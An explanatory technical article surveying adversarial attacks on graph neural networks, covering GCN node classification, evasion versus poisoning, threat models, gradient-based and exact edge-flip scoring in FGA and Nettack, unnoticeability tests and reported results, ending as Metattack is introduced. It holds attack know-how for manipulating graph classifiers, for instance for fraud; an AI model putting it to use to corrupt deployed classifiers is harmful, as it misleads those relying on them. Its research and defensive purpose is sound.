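# Gradient-based attacks on graph neural networks and what they show about vulnerability

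## Node classification on graphs and how it can be attacked

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, made up of nodes, the edges that join them, and usually some data about each node. Its most common task is node classification, in which the model assigns each node to one of a few classes, such as the topic of a scientific paper or the type of a customer in an online shop. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, presented the first study of adversarial attacks on such models for graphs whose nodes carry data. Their attack, Nettack, makes a few small changes to the graph that cause the model to misclassify a node the attacker has chosen. Other researchers have since built many more attacks, most of which use gradients to choose which edges to change. They have also built certificates, which prove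 that no allowed change to the graph can alter a given prediction.

Spammers and fraudsters have reasons to tamper with a network, but graph data also contains accidental errors. In a chapter of *Graph Neural Networks*, Günnemann gives the example of gene interaction networks, which often contain spurious edges. He treats an attack more generally as a way to find out how a model behaves under the worst possible corruption of its data.

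### A citation network and its classifier

The standard example is a citation network. Each node is a paper and each edge is a citation between two papers. Researchers usually ignore which paper cited the other, so the edges have no direction. With $N$ papers, the adjacency matrix $A$ is an $N \times N$ table of zeros and ones, where $A_{uv} = A_{vu} = 1$ if an edge joins papers $u$ and $v$. A second matrix, $X$, has one row per paper and one column per word of a fixed vocabulary, and records which words occur in each paper. $A$ and $X$ together make up an attributed graph. A few papers have topic labels, and the model has to infer the topics of the rest.

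The attack literature most often starts from the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. In its two-layer form the model computes

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\;\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A + I)\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

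The innermost product, $XW^{(0)}$, uses learned weights to turn each paper's words into a list of numbers. Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ then replaces each paper's list with a weighted sum of its own list and its neighbours' lists, which is roughly an average. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The second layer averages over neighbours again, the weights $W^{(1)}$ produce one score per class, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities, so $Z_{vc}$ is the probability that paper $v$ belongs to class $c$. Training adjusts the two weight matrices by gradient descent until the model gives high probability to the right class on the labelled papers.

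An attacker who changes edges affects the classifier through the matrix $\hat{A}$. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives every node an edge to itself, and the diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds the number of edges at each node, including that self-edge. The weight between two joined nodes is one divided by the square root of the product of their counts. Suppose a paper has three citation links, so its count is 4, and one of its neighbours has eight, so its count is 9. The weight between them is 1/6, and the paper's weight on itself is 1/4. If somebody inserts one more edge at the paper, its count rises to 5, its weight on itself drops to 1/5, and its weights on all its old neighbours shrink too. The inserted edge therefore mixes in the new neighbour's words and reduces the weight on the words of the paper and its old neighbours.

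Because there are two rounds of averaging, a prediction depends on nodes up to two steps away. An edge flip, which means adding an edge or deleting an existing one, can therefore change the prediction for a paper that the edge doesn't connect to. But if the learned weights stay fixed, a flip between two papers that are both more than two steps from the target does not change the target's prediction.

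Averaging over neighbours works because papers tend to cite papers on the same topic (homophily), so a neighbour's words are evidence about a paper's own class. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reported an accuracy of 0.798 for a two-layer GCN, against 0.559 for an ordinary two-layer network that ignores the edges. A good part of the GCN's accuracy therefore depends on the edges, which gives anyone who can edit them a way to affect its predictions.

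### Training and test nodes in one graph

In transductive learning, the test data are available during training, and only their labels are hidden. A model that classifies papers in a citation network learns this way. The unlabelled papers, their words and their citations are in the same graph as the labelled ones, and the model averages over all of them during training. In inductive learning, the model is applied to new nodes or new graphs after training, as in most machine learning.

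The distinction matters because the security literature sorts attacks by when they happen. In an evasion attack the model is already trained and its weights stay fixed while the attacker changes the graph. In a poisoning attack the attacker changes the graph first and the model then trains on the result. Günnemann writes both as one optimisation problem. In the notation used here, the attacker looks for

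$$\max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}\left(f_{\theta}(A', X)\right),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}$ measures the attacker's success, and $\Phi(A)$ is the set of changed graphs that the attacker may produce. For evasion, $\theta$ comes from training on the original $A$. For poisoning, $\theta$ comes from training on $A'$, so every candidate graph brings its own trained model with it and the problem becomes much harder.

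Evasion and poisoning are hard to separate on a transductive task. Inserting an edge at an unlabelled paper alters a test input, but the same edge also becomes part of the data for the next training run. Zügner and colleagues conclude that evasion is unrealistic here, since the model's owner would have to retrain it on the manipulated graph. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) likewise pair poisoning with transductive learning and evasion with inductive learning, although they test both. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) also test both in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, scoring each changed graph once with the old weights and once after retraining.

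The same edge changes can give very different accuracy scores in an evasion test and a poisoning test. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, which introduced the poisoning attack Metattack, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) changed a quarter of the edges in a citation network, then tested GCN weights trained on one version of the graph on the other. Weights from the clean graph had an accuracy of 0.85 on that graph and 0.83 on the poisoned one. Weights from the poisoned graph reached only 0.52 on the clean graph, so almost all the damage was in the weights. An evasion test of the same edges would have shown only the drop from 0.85 to 0.83, which is a good reason to check which kind of attack a reported number refers to.

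### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

Attacks also differ in how much information they need. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three levels. A white-box attacker has access to everything, including the model's weights, the graph and the training labels. A gray-box attacker lacks the weights but has the training data and labels, and can use them to train a surrogate model and work out the changes on it before trying them on the victim model. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor the labels, but can see the graph and query the model for its outputs.

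Researchers disagree about which level of attacker knowledge to study. Ngo and colleagues call full access a strong and often unrealistic assumption and work in the gray-box setting. Günnemann prefers white-box attacks, arguing that a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less. Both positions are sound because they answer different questions. The gray-box setting suits a bank that wants to know what a fraudster is likely to achieve, while white-box attacks suit anyone who wants to know how many predictions a few wrong edges could change.

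A targeted attack tries to change the prediction for one chosen node, while a global attack uses one set of changes to cause errors on as many nodes as possible. (Günnemann and others say "local" instead of "targeted", because elsewhere in machine learning a targeted attack is one that forces a particular wrong class.) A targeted attacker may change the original graph differently for each node, so if each attack has the same limit on changes, targeted attacks can overturn at least as many predictions as a global attack. Any edits that spoil a node's prediction in the global attack could also be used in a targeted attack on that node.

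A targeted attack can flip edges at the target node itself (a direct attack) or at other nodes (an influencer attack), in which case the effect reaches the target through the averaging. Zügner and colleagues imagine a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change the classification of another account that is out of reach.

All of this would be trivial if the attacker could rewrite the whole graph, so every study sets a budget $\Delta$, the largest number of changes allowed. For edge flips in an undirected graph the condition is

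$$\sum_{u<v} \left|A_{uv} - A'_{uv}\right| \le \Delta.$$

The sum counts each pair of nodes once. Some papers count changed matrix entries instead, and since every flip changes two entries, their limit is $2\Delta$. Studies of global attacks usually state the budget as a share of the existing edges, such as 5%. For targeted attacks, the budget often depends on the target's degree (its number of edges). Zügner and colleagues set the budget to the degree plus two because they had observed that high-degree nodes are harder to attack.

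The threat set $\Phi(A)$ consists of all the graphs that the rules permit, and those rules usually include more than a budget. Günnemann adds a limit for each node, so that an attacker can't concentrate all the changes in one place. Zügner and colleagues allow a changed graph only if its degree distribution passes a statistical test of similarity to the original, which is meant to keep the changes unnoticeable. Mujkanovic and colleagues use only the budget. Some attacks may also change the words in $X$. A claim about vulnerability is hard to interpret without its threat set, because the same node can be safe under one set and not under another.

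### Margin, vulnerable nodes and robust accuracy

The margin measures how close a prediction is to changing. Pick a reference class $c^*$ for node $v$. The margin on a changed graph $A'$ is the model's score for that class minus its highest score for any other class:

$$m_v(A') = f_\theta(A', X)_{v,c^*} - \max_{c \neq c^*} f_\theta(A', X)_{v,c}.$$

The margin is positive if the model still predicts $c^*$ and negative if it predicts another class. The scores may be probabilities or the raw values before softmax. This choice affects the size of the margin but not its sign.

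In *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) allow the reference class for the margin to be either the true label or the class that the model predicted on the original graph. A negative margin means that the prediction has changed if the reference is the predicted class, and that the prediction is wrong if the reference is the true label. A wrong prediction may already have been wrong before the attack. On unaltered graphs, the GCNs in the Metattack experiments misclassified 16.6% of the unlabelled nodes in one citation network and 28.5% in another. An attack on one of those nodes could even correct the model's prediction, so that the prediction changes but the number of errors falls.

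A vulnerable node, then, is a node whose prediction some graph in the threat set changes. In symbols, with the originally predicted class as the reference and leaving exact ties aside, $v$ is vulnerable when

$$\min_{A' \in \Phi(A)} m_v(A') < 0.$$

This definition doesn't depend on the attacker's skill or knowledge. If even one graph among billions would flip the prediction, the node is vulnerable, whether or not anyone finds that graph. The definition is clearest for evasion, where the weights are fixed and each changed graph has one margin. After poisoning, the margin also depends on randomness in training, so Zügner and colleagues average over ten training runs.

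Robust accuracy, which takes the true labels into account, is the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly on the original graph and on every other graph in the threat set. Suppose a model classifies 834 of 1,000 test papers correctly, and 300 of those 834 are vulnerable. Its robust accuracy is 53.4%. If 100 of the 166 misclassified papers are also vulnerable, the number of vulnerable nodes rises to 400, but robust accuracy stays the same. Many experiments, including those of Zügner and colleagues and Ngo and colleagues, avoid this discrepancy by targeting only correctly classified nodes, for which any changed prediction is an error.

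Papers often report the accuracy that remains after one particular attack. This differs from robust accuracy as defined here because it depends on which changed graphs the attack found. For a global attack, it is also measured on a single changed graph, whereas robust accuracy considers the worst-case graph for each node separately.

### The small graphs behind most results

Two citation networks, Cora-ML and CiteSeer, recur throughout this literature. The early attack papers used the largest connected part of each. For Cora-ML, this part has 2,810 papers and 7,981 edges, with a vocabulary of 2,879 words and seven classes. For CiteSeer, it has 2,110 papers and 3,757 edges, with 3,703 words and six classes. Other versions have nearly the same names, but results from different versions are not strictly comparable. Kipf and Welling's Cora, for example, has 2,708 nodes and 5,429 edges, and their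 Citeseer has 3,327 nodes and 4,732 edges.

Both graphs are sparse. Papers have between five and six edges on average in Cora-ML and between three and four in CiteSeer. A budget of five flips is therefore enough to delete all of a typical CiteSeer paper's citations and add a new one, even though the graph has thousands of edges.

The graphs are also small. Most early attacks dealt with graphs of fewer than 5,000 nodes, according to Ngo and colleagues, whose benchmark covers six datasets, including one large graph and two in which neighbours tend to belong to different classes. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) call the graphs in previous robustness studies "tiny" and report successful targeted attacks on a graph of 111 million nodes and global attacks on one of 2.5 million. Large graphs are therefore vulnerable too, though most of the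 detailed measurements still come from small ones.

Even a small budget leaves a large number of possible attacks to search. Cora-ML has about 3.9 million pairs of nodes whose edges could be flipped, so there are nearly 8 trillion ways to choose just two flips. A direct attack is limited to the 2,809 pairs that include the target, but a budget of five flips still allows more than a quadrillion combinations.

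## Attacking one node: gradient scores and Nettack

A targeted attack can make flips one at a time instead of testing every combination. It scores each possible flip, makes the highest-scoring one, and then rescores the remaining flips on the changed graph. For five flips at one node of Cora-ML, this takes about 14,000 scores instead of more than a quadrillion trials. Attacks differ mainly in how they compute the score. The fast gradient attack uses a gradient, which covers all pairs of nodes in one calculation but only estimates each flip's effect. Nettack uses a simpler stand-in for the victim model, where it can calculate the effect of an edge flip exactly.

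### Scoring edge flips with a gradient

Training a network involves calculating how its loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight. An attacker can make the same calculation for each entry of the adjacency matrix. Only zeros and ones describe a real citation network, but the GCN formula also accepts numbers in between, so the attacker can work out what would happen to the loss if an absent edge had a strength of, say, 0.01. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss on the target node alone, which rises as the model gives less probability to the right class. The gradient for nodes $u$ and $v$ is

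$$g_{uv} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{uv}}.$$

A real flip isn't tiny, because it takes an entry all the way from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The attack assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate over the whole distance. The predicted change in the loss is then

$$s_{uv} = g_{uv}\,(1 - 2A_{uv}).$$

The bracket equals +1 for an absent edge and −1 for an existing one. An absent edge with a gradient of 0.8 therefore scores 0.8, while an existing edge with a gradient of −1.1 scores 1.1, so deleting the existing edge looks better than adding the absent one. An existing edge with a gradient of 2 scores −2. Strengthening it would help the attacker, but edges in this graph are either present or absent, so the only possible change is to delete it, which would work against the attacker.

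Backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates gradients during training, gives the values for all 3.9 million pairs of nodes in Cora-ML in one pass through the network. To measure the same effects by trial, the attacker would have to run the model once per pair.

### The fast gradient attack

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, built the fast gradient attack (FGA) on this score. They train a two-layer GCN on the original graph and compute the gradient of the target's loss. Because an undirected edge occupies two entries of the matrix, they average $g_{uv}$ and $g_{vu}$. They then flip the pair with the largest absolute gradient, skipping existing edges with a positive gradient and absent edges with a negative one. Each flip also changes the weights of the other edges at the two nodes, so they recompute the gradients on the changed graph before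 the next flip. They stop when the budget runs out.

To test FGA, Chen and colleagues chose 20 nodes from each class, allowed up to 20 flips per node and retrained the GCN on the changed graph. On the Cora citation network, the direct version made the GCN misclassify every target, using 3.21 flips on average. The indirect version, which leaves the target's own edges alone, succeeded on 88% of targets and used 6.77 flips on average. A simpler method, which deletes random edges at the target and adds edges to nodes of other classes, succeeded on 55%, so choosing flips by gradient works considerably better than just linking a paper to the wrong topics. Random flips anywhere in the graph succeeded on 6%.

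*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) includes a gradient method for attackers who have access to gradients, and a reinforcement-learning attack that needs only the model's predicted labels. *MGA* (2020) adds momentum to FGA, so that gradients from earlier steps also affect the next choice.

The score is still in use. In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build on FGA to distort a model's confidence in a prediction without changing the predicted class. They found that a single flip could move the probabilities far enough to change the class. To make this happen less often, they added a step that uses gradients to estimate whether a flip would change the class.

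### Why the gradient can pick the wrong edge

A small example shows how the ranking can fail. Suppose a node's margin is the average evidence over itself and its neighbours, where positive evidence supports the correct class. (A GCN repeats a weighted average, but a plain average is enough to show the problem.) The node's own evidence is +1 and its two neighbours have +4 and −2, so the margin is $(1 + 4 - 2)/3 = 1$. The attacker can make one flip, either inserting an edge to a node with evidence −3 or deleting the edge to the +4 neighbour.

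For the insertion, let $a$ be the strength of the new edge. The margin and its slope are

$$m(a) = \frac{3 - 3a}{3 + a}, \qquad m'(a) = -\frac{12}{(3+a)^2}.$$

The edge is absent at the start, so the gradient is the slope at $a = 0$, which is −1.33. For the deletion, let $b$ be the strength of the edge to the +4 neighbour. Now

$$m(b) = \frac{4b - 1}{2 + b}, \qquad m'(b) = \frac{9}{(2+b)^2}.$$

This edge is present at the start, and the slope at $b = 1$ is 1. Deleting the edge changes $b$ from 1 to 0, so the predicted change is −1.

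| Flip | Change predicted from the gradient | Exact change | New margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert an edge to the −3 node | −1.33 | −1 | 0 |
| Delete the edge to the +4 neighbour | −1 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

A gradient attack would insert the edge, because −1.33 is the larger predicted drop. But the insertion would only reduce the margin to zero, which is a tie rather than an error. Deleting the edge to the +4 neighbour would have changed the prediction, so the gradient attack misses a single flip that works.

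The gradient is inaccurate here because each flip changes the number of items in the average. Suppose the average covers $n$ items, counting the node itself. The gradient takes the difference between the other node's evidence and the margin and divides it by $n$, while the exact calculation divides it by $n+1$ for an insertion and by $n-1$ for a deletion. The gradient therefore overestimates the effect of insertions and underestimates the effect of deletions. Its predictions are off by a third with three items and by about 1% with 100. In this simple model, the error is largest at nodes with few edges, which include most papers in a citation network.

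The gradient of a plain average at least has the right sign, but in a real attack even the sign can be wrong. Zügner and colleagues plotted the attacker's loss as one entry of the matrix goes from 0 to 1, along with the straight line predicted by the gradient. The line often gave the wrong loss at 1, and in some of their examples it sloped in the wrong direction. This can happen when the loss rises at first and then falls below its starting point, so that a flip that looks helpful to the attacker strengthens the correct prediction.

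ReLU can cause another kind of error. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, point out that ReLU's output rises by 1 when its input goes from 0 to 1, yet software sets the gradient at 0 to 0. A ranking based on that gradient would give the change a score of 0.

### Integrated gradients

One remedy is to average the slope over the whole path instead of measuring it only at the starting point. When a single entry moves from 0 to 1, this average equals the exact change. In the example above, the slope for the insertion goes from −1.33 to −0.75 as the new edge reaches full strength, and averages −1. The slope for the edge to the +4 neighbour rises from 1 to 2.25 as the edge disappears, and averages 1.5. Both averages match the true changes in size.

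This is the idea behind integrated gradients, a method that researchers first used to explain the predictions of image classifiers. For a function $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline input $x'$, the score of entry $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Wu and colleagues adapted integrated gradients to graphs. To score deletions, they use a matrix of zeros as the baseline and follow the path from there to the actual graph. To score insertions, they use a matrix of ones as the baseline. They approximate the integral by averaging the gradient over a fixed number of points on the path, with more points for nodes with small margins. The whole matrix moves along the path at once, so they can score all the edges together. But each edge's score then depends on how the other edges change along the path, so it may not equal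 the exact effect of flipping that edge alone.

As a check, Wu and colleagues deleted the edges around one target node one at a time and recorded how the prediction changed. Most edges had almost no influence. Ordinary gradients gave nearly every edge some importance, whereas integrated gradients with 20 points closely matched the measured effects. However, the check covers only one node and only deletions.

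They also compared attacks on 100 random nodes from each of three graphs. After attacks using ordinary gradients of the model's output, the model still classified 4% of the nodes correctly on Cora, 6% on Citeseer and 4% on a network of political blogs. With integrated gradients, those figures fell to 0%, 1% and 1%. The improvement is consistent but small, because the ordinary gradients had already left few nodes correctly classified. An imperfect ranking can still lead to a successful attack when several different flips would work.

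Researchers have kept looking for better ways to score individual edges. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) proposes measuring how much "noise" each inserted link adds, partly because it is hard to tell why existing attacks select particular changes.

### Nettack's simplified model

Nettack deals with the unreliable gradient by changing the model. Its surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU step. Once ReLU is gone, the two weight matrices merge into a single matrix $W$ and the model becomes

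$$Z' = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}^2 X W\right).$$

This formula describes a weighted vote. Each row of $XW$ holds the evidence that one paper's words provide for each class. The row of $\hat{A}^2$ for the target $v_0$ holds each paper's weight in the target's prediction. These weights are zero for every paper more than two steps away.

The attacker trains the surrogate once on the original graph and then keeps $W$ fixed. Softmax subtracts the same amount from the log-score of every class, so it makes no difference to the gap between two classes and the attacker can leave it out. The surrogate loss is

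$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c \neq c_{\mathrm{old}}} \left[\hat{A}^2 X W\right]_{v_0 c} - \left[\hat{A}^2 X W\right]_{v_0 c_{\mathrm{old}}},$$

where $c_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the class that the attacker wants the model to abandon. This is the surrogate's margin with the sign reversed. When it becomes positive, the surrogate misclassifies the target.

The surrogate also lets the attacker work without the victim's weights. Jin and colleagues therefore class Nettack as a gray-box attack, and FGA and integrated gradients as white-box attacks.

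### Exact scores for edges

For each edge that the rules allow it to flip, Nettack calculates what $\mathcal{L}_s$ would be after the flip. Recomputing $\hat{A}^2$ from scratch for thousands of candidates would be slow, but Zügner and colleagues proved that each of its entries can be updated in constant time. To see why, write $\tilde{a}_{uk}$ for the entries of $A + I$ and $d_k$ for the number of edges at node $k$, including its edge to itself. Then

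$$\left[\hat{A}^2\right]_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}} \sum_k \frac{\tilde{a}_{uk}\,\tilde{a}_{kv}}{d_k}.$$

The sum runs over all the two-step routes from $u$ to $v$, where $k$ is the node in the middle. Flipping the edge between nodes $m$ and $n$ changes only the counts $d_m$ and $d_n$, and it adds or removes only routes with $m$ or $n$ in the middle. All the other terms stay the same. With a prime for values after the flip, the new entry is

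$$\left[\hat{A}'^2\right]_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d'_u d'_v}}\left(\sqrt{d_u d_v}\left[\hat{A}^2\right]_{uv} + \sum_{k \in \{m,n\}}\left(\frac{\tilde{a}'_{uk}\tilde{a}'_{kv}}{d'_k} - \frac{\tilde{a}_{uk}\tilde{a}_{kv}}{d_k}\right)\right).$$

Nettack needs only the entries in the target's row of this matrix for nodes within two steps of the target. It multiplies the updated row by $XW$, which it has already computed, and calculates the new loss from the result.

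Unlike FGA, Nettack doesn't use gradients to choose edges. Wu and colleagues describe it as a greedy method. It compares the exact loss after each possible flip, so it would choose the right flip in the example with the +4 neighbour. But these losses are exact only for the surrogate. The victim has a ReLU step that the surrogate lacks, and its weights may be different.

Nettack does use a gradient when it changes words, and here the gradient causes no error. If the attacker fixes the strongest rival class $c$, the surrogate loss is linear in $X$. Adding word $i$ to paper $u$ changes it by

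$$\Upsilon_{ui} = \left[\hat{A}^2\right]_{v_0 u}\left(W_{ic} - W_{i c_{\mathrm{old}}}\right),$$

and deleting the word changes it by the same amount with the opposite sign. The first factor is the weight of paper $u$ in the target's prediction, and the bracket is how strongly the word favours the rival class. If another class overtakes $c$ after the change, the true loss is even higher than this calculation predicts.

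In each round, Nettack finds the best edge flip and the best word change, makes whichever gives the higher loss, and then repeats the search on the new graph. It stops when it has used up the budget $\Delta$. Because it picks the best single change each time, the whole set of changes may not be the best possible.

The running time is proportional to

$$\Delta \cdot |\mathcal{A}| \cdot (N \cdot t + D),$$

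where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of nodes that the attacker controls, $N$ is the number of nodes in the graph, $t$ is the number of nodes within two steps of the target and $D$ is the size of the vocabulary. A direct attack has $|\mathcal{A}| = 1$. The time grows linearly with the budget, but every round has to go through the candidate edges again. When Chen and colleagues timed both attacks on Cora, Nettack took much longer than FGA.

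Jin and colleagues consider Nettack too slow for large graphs. They describe a faster successor, Fasttack, which ranks possible changes by impact and makes the highest-ranked ones. Its design drew on a statistical analysis of the changes Nettack tends to make. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, the extended journal version of the Nettack paper, also reports patterns in the attacks.

### Tests for unnoticeable changes

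Nettack only considers changes that pass two statistical tests, one for edges and one for words. Zügner and colleagues needed these tests because nobody can inspect a graph of thousands of nodes by eye.

The test for edges concerns the degree distribution. In many real networks, the number of nodes with degree $x$ falls roughly in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$, a pattern known as a power law. Nettack estimates $\alpha$ for the original graph, for the changed graph and for both sets of degrees combined. It then computes

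$$\Lambda = -2\,\ell(H_0) + 2\,\ell(H_1),$$

where $\ell(H_0)$ is the log-likelihood of the degrees if one power law produced both graphs, and $\ell(H_1)$ is the log-likelihood if each graph has its own. A large $\Lambda$ means that the two distributions look different. Nettack accepts a flip only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004. This is a strict limit, since two samples from the same power law would exceed it 95% of the time. A flip changes only two degrees, so Nettack can update $\Lambda$ in constant time as well.

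The test is strict about the degree distribution of the whole graph, but not about the target's own degree. A paper with three citations could gain several more without much effect on the distribution over 2,810 papers, though anyone looking at that paper might notice. The test does restrict larger attacks, since without it the degree distribution moved further from the original as the number of flips grew. Zügner and colleagues' project page lists a sign error in one of the 2018 paper's formulas and mentions a corrected version of the code from December 2021, so older runs may have used a slightly different test.

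The other test applies to words. Deleting a word is always allowed, because it can't create a strange combination. To decide whether word $i$ may be added to paper $u$, Nettack looks at which words have appeared together somewhere in the original data. It imagines picking a random word from the paper and then moving to a random word that has appeared alongside it. The probability of arriving at word $i$ is

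$$p(i \mid S_u) = \frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j \in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j},$$

where $S_u$ is the set of words in the paper, $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ have appeared together and 0 otherwise, and $d_j$ is the number of different words that have appeared with $j$. Nettack allows the addition if this probability is more than half of the highest value that any word could reach. A very common word has a large $d_j$ and so contributes little, which means that a new word must fit with the paper's more specific vocabulary.

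The test changes which words Nettack adds. Without the test, Nettack put "david" into papers on neural networks and "chemical" into papers on probabilistic models. With it, the most frequent changes to neural-network papers involved words such as "probabilistic" and "bayesian", which are common in machine learning but are associated with a different class.

Both tests shrink the threat set, so an attacker who ignores them may still succeed with the same budget on a node where Nettack fails.

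### The 2018 experiment

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack on Cora-ML, CiteSeer and PolBlogs, a network of 1,222 political blogs with 16,714 links and no word features. They labelled 20% of the nodes, using half for training and half to decide when to stop. From the test nodes that the surrogate classified correctly, they chose 40 targets: the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest and 20 at random. The budget for each attack was the target's degree plus two. They retrained the victim ten times after each attack and repeated the procedure for five random splits.

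"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data" compares Nettack with two other direct attacks. A gradient baseline inserts and deletes edges at the target according to the gradient, and a random baseline connects the target to randomly chosen nodes of other classes. The paper also runs Nettack as an influencer attack through five random neighbours of the target. The table gives the share of targets that a retrained GCN still classified correctly.

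| Attack | Cora-ML | CiteSeer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean graph) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gradient baseline | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Random edges to other classes | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The clean shares are below 1 because the GCN misclassified some targets that the surrogate had got right.

On the two citation networks, Nettack's direct attack left almost no targets correctly classified, but the gradient baseline did nearly as well. Nettack could also change words there, while the baseline could only change edges, so better edge scores may not explain all of the small difference. The difference is much larger on PolBlogs, which has no words to change. The gradient baseline left 41% of targets correctly classified there, and Nettack left 6%. The baseline was even slightly less effective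 on PolBlogs than adding random edges to blogs of the other class. Zügner and colleagues attribute the baseline's weakness to its poor estimates on discrete data.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite order. With up to 20 flips per target, direct FGA succeeded on 100% of targets on Cora and 86% on PolBlogs, compared with 93% and 83% for Nettack. FGA used gradients from a full GCN and had no degree test, while Nettack used a linear surrogate and its changes had to pass the test. The two studies also used different budgets and chose targets differently. Wu and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on 40 nodes of Cora-ML, and a gradient attack and Nettack each left 2.5% of them correctly classified. The evidence that exact scores produce stronger attacks is therefore mixed, and most of the evidence in Nettack's favour comes from one graph in one study.

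The budget also explains part of Nettack's success. A budget of the target's degree plus two is enough to delete all of its edges and insert two new ones, so a direct attacker can replace the target's whole neighbourhood if the changes pass the degree test. On PolBlogs, where a blog has about 27 links on average, a typical budget is close to 30 flips. The attack often needed far fewer changes. On Cora-ML, the surrogate misclassified the target after an average of about three changes to edges or words.

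The results by degree need the same caution. Zügner and colleagues reported the share of correctly classified targets in five ranges of degree.

| Degree of target | Clean graph | After Nettack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.878 | 0.003 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.823 | 0.009 |
| 11 to 20 | 1.0 | 0.014 |
| 21 to 100 | 1.0 | 0.036 |
| 100 or more | 1.0 | 0.05 |

High-degree nodes look only slightly harder to attack when the budget grows with degree, as it did here, from four flips for a node with two edges to 102 for a node with 100. With a fixed budget they are much harder to attack, because a few flips have little effect on an average over many neighbours. Chen and colleagues allowed 20 flips for every target, and on PolBlogs direct FGA succeeded on 86% of ordinary targets but only 45% of the 40 blogs with the most links. Nettack's success rate fell from 83% to 10%.

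The influencer attack was much weaker than the direct attack. On Cora-ML it reduced the share of targets classified correctly from 0.90 to 0.67, a smaller drop than random edges at the target itself caused. On PolBlogs it made little difference. An attacker who controls a few of a node's neighbours can sometimes change the model's prediction for that node, but control over the node's own edges is far more useful.

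The changes that Nettack found don't depend on the details of the GCN, since they also worked on Column Network, a graph neural network with a different design, and DeepWalk, which learns from random walks through the graph and ignores words. After direct Nettack attacks on Cora-ML, Column Network classified only 0.17 of the targets correctly, and DeepWalk only 0.02. The attack was less effective against Column Network on PolBlogs, where the model still classified 0.47 of the targets correctly.

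The attacker does not need to see the whole graph either. Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack only the part of the graph closest to the target, trained the surrogate on that part, and then copied the changes into the full graph. A direct attack still did substantial damage with 10% of the graph, while an influencer attack needed about 75%.

The changes may carry over so well partly because they follow a simple pattern. Wu and colleagues found that Nettack and the gradient attacks inserted edges more often than they deleted them, and tended to link the target to papers with different words and labels. For one target paper with three citations, Nettack deleted an edge to a paper with similar words and inserted edges to two papers that shared no words with the target.

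This pattern makes the attack easier to counter. When Wu and colleagues removed every edge between papers with no words in common and then trained the GCN, the share of target nodes it classified correctly under Nettack on Cora-ML rose from 0.025 to 0.600. Accuracy on the clean graph barely changed. But Nettack did not account for the filter when choosing edges, so this result doesn't show what an attacker who knew about it could achieve.

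Nettack calculates its scores with weights learned from the original graph, but the model in these tests was trained on the changed one. Zügner and colleagues ran the direct attack on a GCN with fixed weights and on a retrained GCN, and both misclassified almost every target. They concluded that the surrogate approximates even the retrained model well enough. This is plausible for an attack on one node, because the GCN learns its weights from about 280 labelled papers on Cora-ML, and a few flips around a single target are unlikely to change those weights much.

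## Attacking the training graph: Metattack

Nettack can keep its surrogate's weights fixed because a few flips around one node hardly change what a model learns. A global attack makes hundreds of flips, so a model trained on the changed graph may learn quite different weights, which affect every prediction. Zügner and Günnemann designed Metattack to exploit this. For each possible flip, it estimates how much the model's loss would rise after training on the changed graph.

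### Poisoning as a two-level problem

The attacker picks a graph $A'$, the model's owner trains on it, and only then can anyone count the errors. In symbols, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{A' \in \Phi(A)} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*(A')}(A', X)\big), \qquad \theta^*(A') = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{train}}\big(f_{\theta}(A', X)\big).$$

The outer problem is a search over graphs, and the inner problem is ordinary training, which minimises the loss on the labelled papers. Just to compare single edge flips by trial on Cora-ML, an attacker would have to train 3.9 million models, one per changed graph.

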